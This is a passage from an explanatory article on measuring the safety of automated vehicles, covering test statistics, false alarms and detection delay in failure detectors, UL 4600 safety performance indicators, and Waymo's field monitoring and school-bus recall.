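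*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives an example of how demanding such bounds are. It draws on BMW's Personal Pilot L3, a system that drives while a person stays ready to take over. In the example, the car ahead swerves round a vehicle stopped between two lanes, and the automated car behind has to react too. To meet its risk budget, the automated car may fail in at most 5 of every 10 million such encounters. The paper estimates that showing this would take about 2 million trials without a failure. By the calculation above, that many trials would give only 63% confidence. Reaching 95% would take 6 million, and neither number is practical on a test track.

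The paper proposes separate channels for radar, camera and lidar (a laser scanner), any two of which can together trigger emergency braking. If each channel misses with probability q and their errors are independent, the system's miss probability is about 3q². Each channel then needs a miss rate of only about 4 in 10,000, which about 7,300 trials without a miss can support.

The paper describes the channels as "(mostly) independent", but if something blinds two of them at once in even one encounter out of 100,000, the system fails at least 20 times as often as the budget allows. A test of 7,300 encounters would have only a 7% chance of including such a case.

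### Why most alarms are false

A detector that checks every trip could replace most of the human reviewing. Suppose it raises an alarm on 90% of wrong outcomes and has a false alarm rate of 1%. Its balanced accuracy is then 94.5%, much better than the best video judges of robot arms. Applied to the 500,000 reported successes, one in 10,000 of which is wrong, it gives these results:

| | Outcome wrong | Outcome right |
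|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 45 | about 5,000 |
| No alarm | 5 | about 494,950 |

Fewer than 1% of the alarms are genuine, even though the detector's error rates are low. Correct trips outnumber wrong ones by about 10,000 to 1, so false alarms on even 1% of correct trips would far outnumber the wrong trips. For half of the alarms to be genuine, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 11,000 correct trips.

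Whether 5,000 false alarms a week are acceptable depends on what an alarm does. If each one sends a recording to a reviewer who needs five minutes, reviewing them takes about 420 hours a week, or the work of ten or eleven people, which is far less than reviewing every trip would take. If each one stops a car in traffic, the needless stops would probably do more harm than the detector prevents.

A second check with the same error rates helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first's. The table compares that case with one in which the second check repeats 30% of the first's false alarms and half of its misses.

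| When the system raises an alarm | Errors | True alarms | False alarms | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check only | | 45 | 5,000 | 5 |
| Both checks agree | Independent | 40.5 | 50 | 9.5 |
| Both checks agree | Correlated | 42.5 | 1,500 | 7.5 |
| Either check is enough | Independent | 49.5 | 9,950 | 0.5 |
| Either check is enough | Correlated | 47.5 | 8,500 | 2.5 |

Requiring agreement between independent checks cuts false alarms from 5,000 to 50, so 45% of the remaining alarms are genuine, but it also about doubles the number of missed failures. If the checks' errors are correlated, 1,500 false alarms remain, and fewer than 3% of the alarms are genuine.

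Each check has the same 90% and 1% rates in every row when tested alone, so finding the correlation requires testing the checks together on the same trips.

The 90% detection rate is harder to verify than the 1% false alarm rate. Reviewing the alarms shows how many are false, but the five missed failures are among nearly 495,000 trips without an alarm. An operator would have to review about 223,000 of those trips to have a 95% chance of finding even one miss. It is more practical to test the detector on staged failures or on failures that people outside the company have reported.

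### Alarms that arrive too late

A detection rate also depends on how late an alarm can come and still count. Detection delay is the time between evidence of a failure becoming available and the alarm. For a car approaching a flood, the alarm must come while the car can still stop before the water. At 40 mph, the speed limit on the flooded road in San Antonio, a car that takes 1 second to respond and brakes at 3 m/s² needs about 71 m to stop.

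Suppose engineers stage 50 approaches to standing water at that speed and record where each alarm occurs.

| What counts as a detection | Approaches | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| An alarm at any time | 45 | 90% |
| An alarm before the car reaches the water | 38 | 76% |
| An alarm at least 71 m before the water | 24 | 48% |

A developer could truthfully advertise this detector as catching 90% of floods, even though it leaves the car enough room to stop in fewer than half of them. An alarm after the car enters the water may still help to get passengers out or call a tow truck, but it counts as a miss if the detector's purpose is to keep the car out of the water.

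The average delay can also be misleading because it leaves out missed failures, which have no delay. A detector that catches only large, obvious floods may have a shorter average delay than one that also catches some of the difficult ones but takes longer to do so.

Some ways of reducing false alarms make the delay longer. If a detector checks the scene twice a second and raises an alarm only after five positive results in a row, the alarm comes 2 seconds after the first positive result. A car moving at 40 mph travels 36 m in that time.

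An early alarm doesn't guarantee a safe outcome either. A test that recorded only alarms could count a run like the one in San Antonio as a success, because that car detected the flood before driving in. The tester should also record whether the car stayed out of the water.

The deadline is different for a fleet. In the Bay Area work zones, an alarm just after the first of the seven entries would have been too late for that car but perhaps early enough for the others. An operator can therefore measure both the delay until the car's own last stopping point and the delay until the next car arrives.

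### Evidence from outside the planner

Passengers and police see failures that a planner misses, and their reports don't depend on its map or pose estimate. According to the legal blog Inside Global Tech, police in California have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" since 1 July 2026 when they observe an alleged traffic violation, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond. Such reports over-represent failures that happen in front of people.

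Physical records can reveal some of the failures that a planner's own success signal misses. Hard braking appears in accelerometer readings even when the pose estimate is wrong, and a towing invoice shows that a car didn't drive away under its own power. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announces that the agency will collect data on hard braking, immobilised vehicles, system failures and miles driven, along with expanded collision reports.

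California previously required companies to report "disengagements", every instance of a car leaving autonomous mode during testing, including routine and precautionary interventions. The California DMV dropped this requirement because it gave no meaningful insight into safety, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. The replacement requires companies to report when a test driver takes over after a malfunction that stops the system from driving reliably.

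The new data should be more useful, but they can still miss a false success. For example, a smooth drive along a closed, empty lane involves no hard braking, immobilisation or malfunction, so it could appear only as additional miles.

Comparing routes with closure and flood records can find such a trip. California's new rules create another useful record, because local emergency officials can now electronically order companies to keep their cars out of an area. A company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave. Since officials outside the company define and date each restricted area, an auditor can look for cars that entered it.

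The comparison can be wrong in two ways. If the logged route comes from the same pose estimate that misled the planner, the auditor may place the car on the wrong side of the boundary. A separate satellite position or a roadside camera is better evidence. The closure record may also be wrong. If a crew was due to finish at 5 a.m. but reopened the lane at 3, every car that used it in those two hours would appear to have violated the closure.

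Replaying a trip in simulation can show what a new detector would have done with the same sensor data. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) points out that recorded traffic doesn't react to the car in a simple replay. If the detector would have made the car brake, the recording no longer shows what would have happened next, and the engineer needs a simulator in which other vehicles respond. Neither kind of simulation supplies the true outcome by itself. For example, if the sensors never picked up some traffic cones, a replay won't contain them unless somebody adds them from another record.

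Evaluators can also use outside reports to estimate how many failures a detector misses. Suppose passengers and police report 20 wrong outcomes, and the detector had already raised an alarm on 18 of them. If people notice failures independently of the detector, its detection rate is about 90%, although with only 20 cases the true rate could plausibly be between 68% and 99%. If the detector raised 45 true alarms in total, the estimated number of wrong outcomes is 45 / 0.9 = 50, including those that nobody has found.

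The independence assumption probably doesn't hold, because people and detectors both tend to notice dramatic failures. The true detection rate is therefore likely to be lower than estimated, and the number of undiscovered failures higher.

### Safety performance indicators

An operator that collects all this evidence must still decide when a number is bad enough to act on. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, addresses this with safety performance indicators. These indicators are attached to the company's safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment.

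*A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an indicator as a measured quantity with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the company has to revise its argument. Smooth cornering is worth measuring for passengers' comfort, but neither it nor the number of completed trips is a safety performance indicator unless the safety case relies on it.

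For the delivery van and the creek, some indicators might be:

| Claim in the safety case | Measurement | The claim fails if |
|---|---|---|
| The van stays out of floods | Crossings made while the gauge showed water on the road | There is at least one |
| The map receives closures in time | Share of closures on the map before a van reaches them | It is below 99% |
| Arrivals are at the right house | Wrong houses found in a random sample of deliveries | There is more than 1 in 1,000 |
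| Reviewers notice wrong outcomes | Share of planted wrong trips that they catch | It is below 90% |

The indicator in the top row is lagging, because it changes only after a van has entered the water. The closure indicator is leading, because late map updates can reveal the problem before that happens. UL 4600 doesn't allow a company to rely on lagging indicators alone, according to Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*.

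When incidents are rare, a detector that seldom raises false alarms can still miss most real violations. Koopman and Kane describe a safety case that allows one incident of a given type per 100 million km. A single incident doesn't disprove that claim, so the company has to look at the whole fleet's history. Suppose it rejects the claim after four incidents in 100 million km. A fleet whose true rate equals the limit would reach four by chance only 2% of the time. But a fleet with three times the permitted rate would reach four only 35% of the time, so in most cases the company would continue to believe a false claim.

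An indicator can therefore have its own kind of false success. Ratiu and colleagues point out that a violated indicator means the claim is false, but the claim can also be false when the indicator is not violated. They propose further indicators that monitor the set of indicators itself, including one that detects losses that occurred although no indicator lower in the argument had been violated. If a van drove into the creek while the figures for map updates and gauges were all within limits, the company would know that it was measuring the wrong things.

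UL's *Intent and key principles* states that UL 4600 does not set pass/fail criteria for safety or acceptable levels of risk, so companies choose their own thresholds. Two companies could follow the standard and tolerate very different rates of false success, so an outsider would need to see their thresholds as well as their claims of compliance.

### What Waymo and its regulators publish

Waymo has described its field monitoring in general terms. *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) introduces the Critic, a set of models that search Waymo's driving logs for problems and assess driving quality. Waymo's 2026 post adds that the Critic examines simulated driving and the millions of miles the cars drive each week, and leaves the most complex cases to engineers. Waymo writes that without a good Critic, the driving software risks judging its own performance.

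The posts don't give the Critic's miss rate, its false alarm rate, or how many ordinary trips people review at random. The 2025 post says the Critic and the driving software are both built on the Waymo Foundation Model, so they may miss the same failures. Waymo also uses feedback from riders and communities, which could reveal some of those.

The school-bus recall is the best public example of this monitoring. In its recall report on NHTSA's website, Waymo gives the dates, the software mechanism and the number of related citations (12). It also explains that monitoring found an event that no police officer had cited, and that engineers then studied a rise in the rate of such events. But it doesn't give the rate, the total number of events or the number of stopped buses its cars encountered.

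Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board also considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. Mauricio Peña, the company's chief safety officer, told the San Antonio television station KSAT that the updated software performed better than human drivers in this respect (*Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025). Neither the recall report nor Peña's statement includes figures for that comparison. NHTSA later found that most of the incidents came after the repair, which doesn't disprove his claim but makes the missing figures more important.

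NHTSA has relied heavily on incident counts from outside Waymo. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an NHTSA official cited 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented, and asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving at pick-up and drop-off times and whether it had a suitable software fix.

Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a company will have to report its test miles, collisions, braking events and immobilised vehicles, and describe its safety case, before it can deploy a driverless service. The department requires the company to describe how the evidence supports the safety case, but not to submit all of that evidence. A company could therefore describe its monitoring without providing the data needed to recalculate a miss rate.

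Waymo could estimate its monitoring's miss rate from the school bus incidents. Besides the 19 in Austin, schools in Atlanta recorded 6, according to The Straits Times. Waymo could check how many of these 25 its monitoring had flagged before anyone outside the company reported them. If it had flagged all 25, the miss rate for incidents like those would be no more than about 12%, by the rule of three. If it had flagged only 15, the best estimate would be 40%. Waymo doesn't appear to have published how many it flagged.
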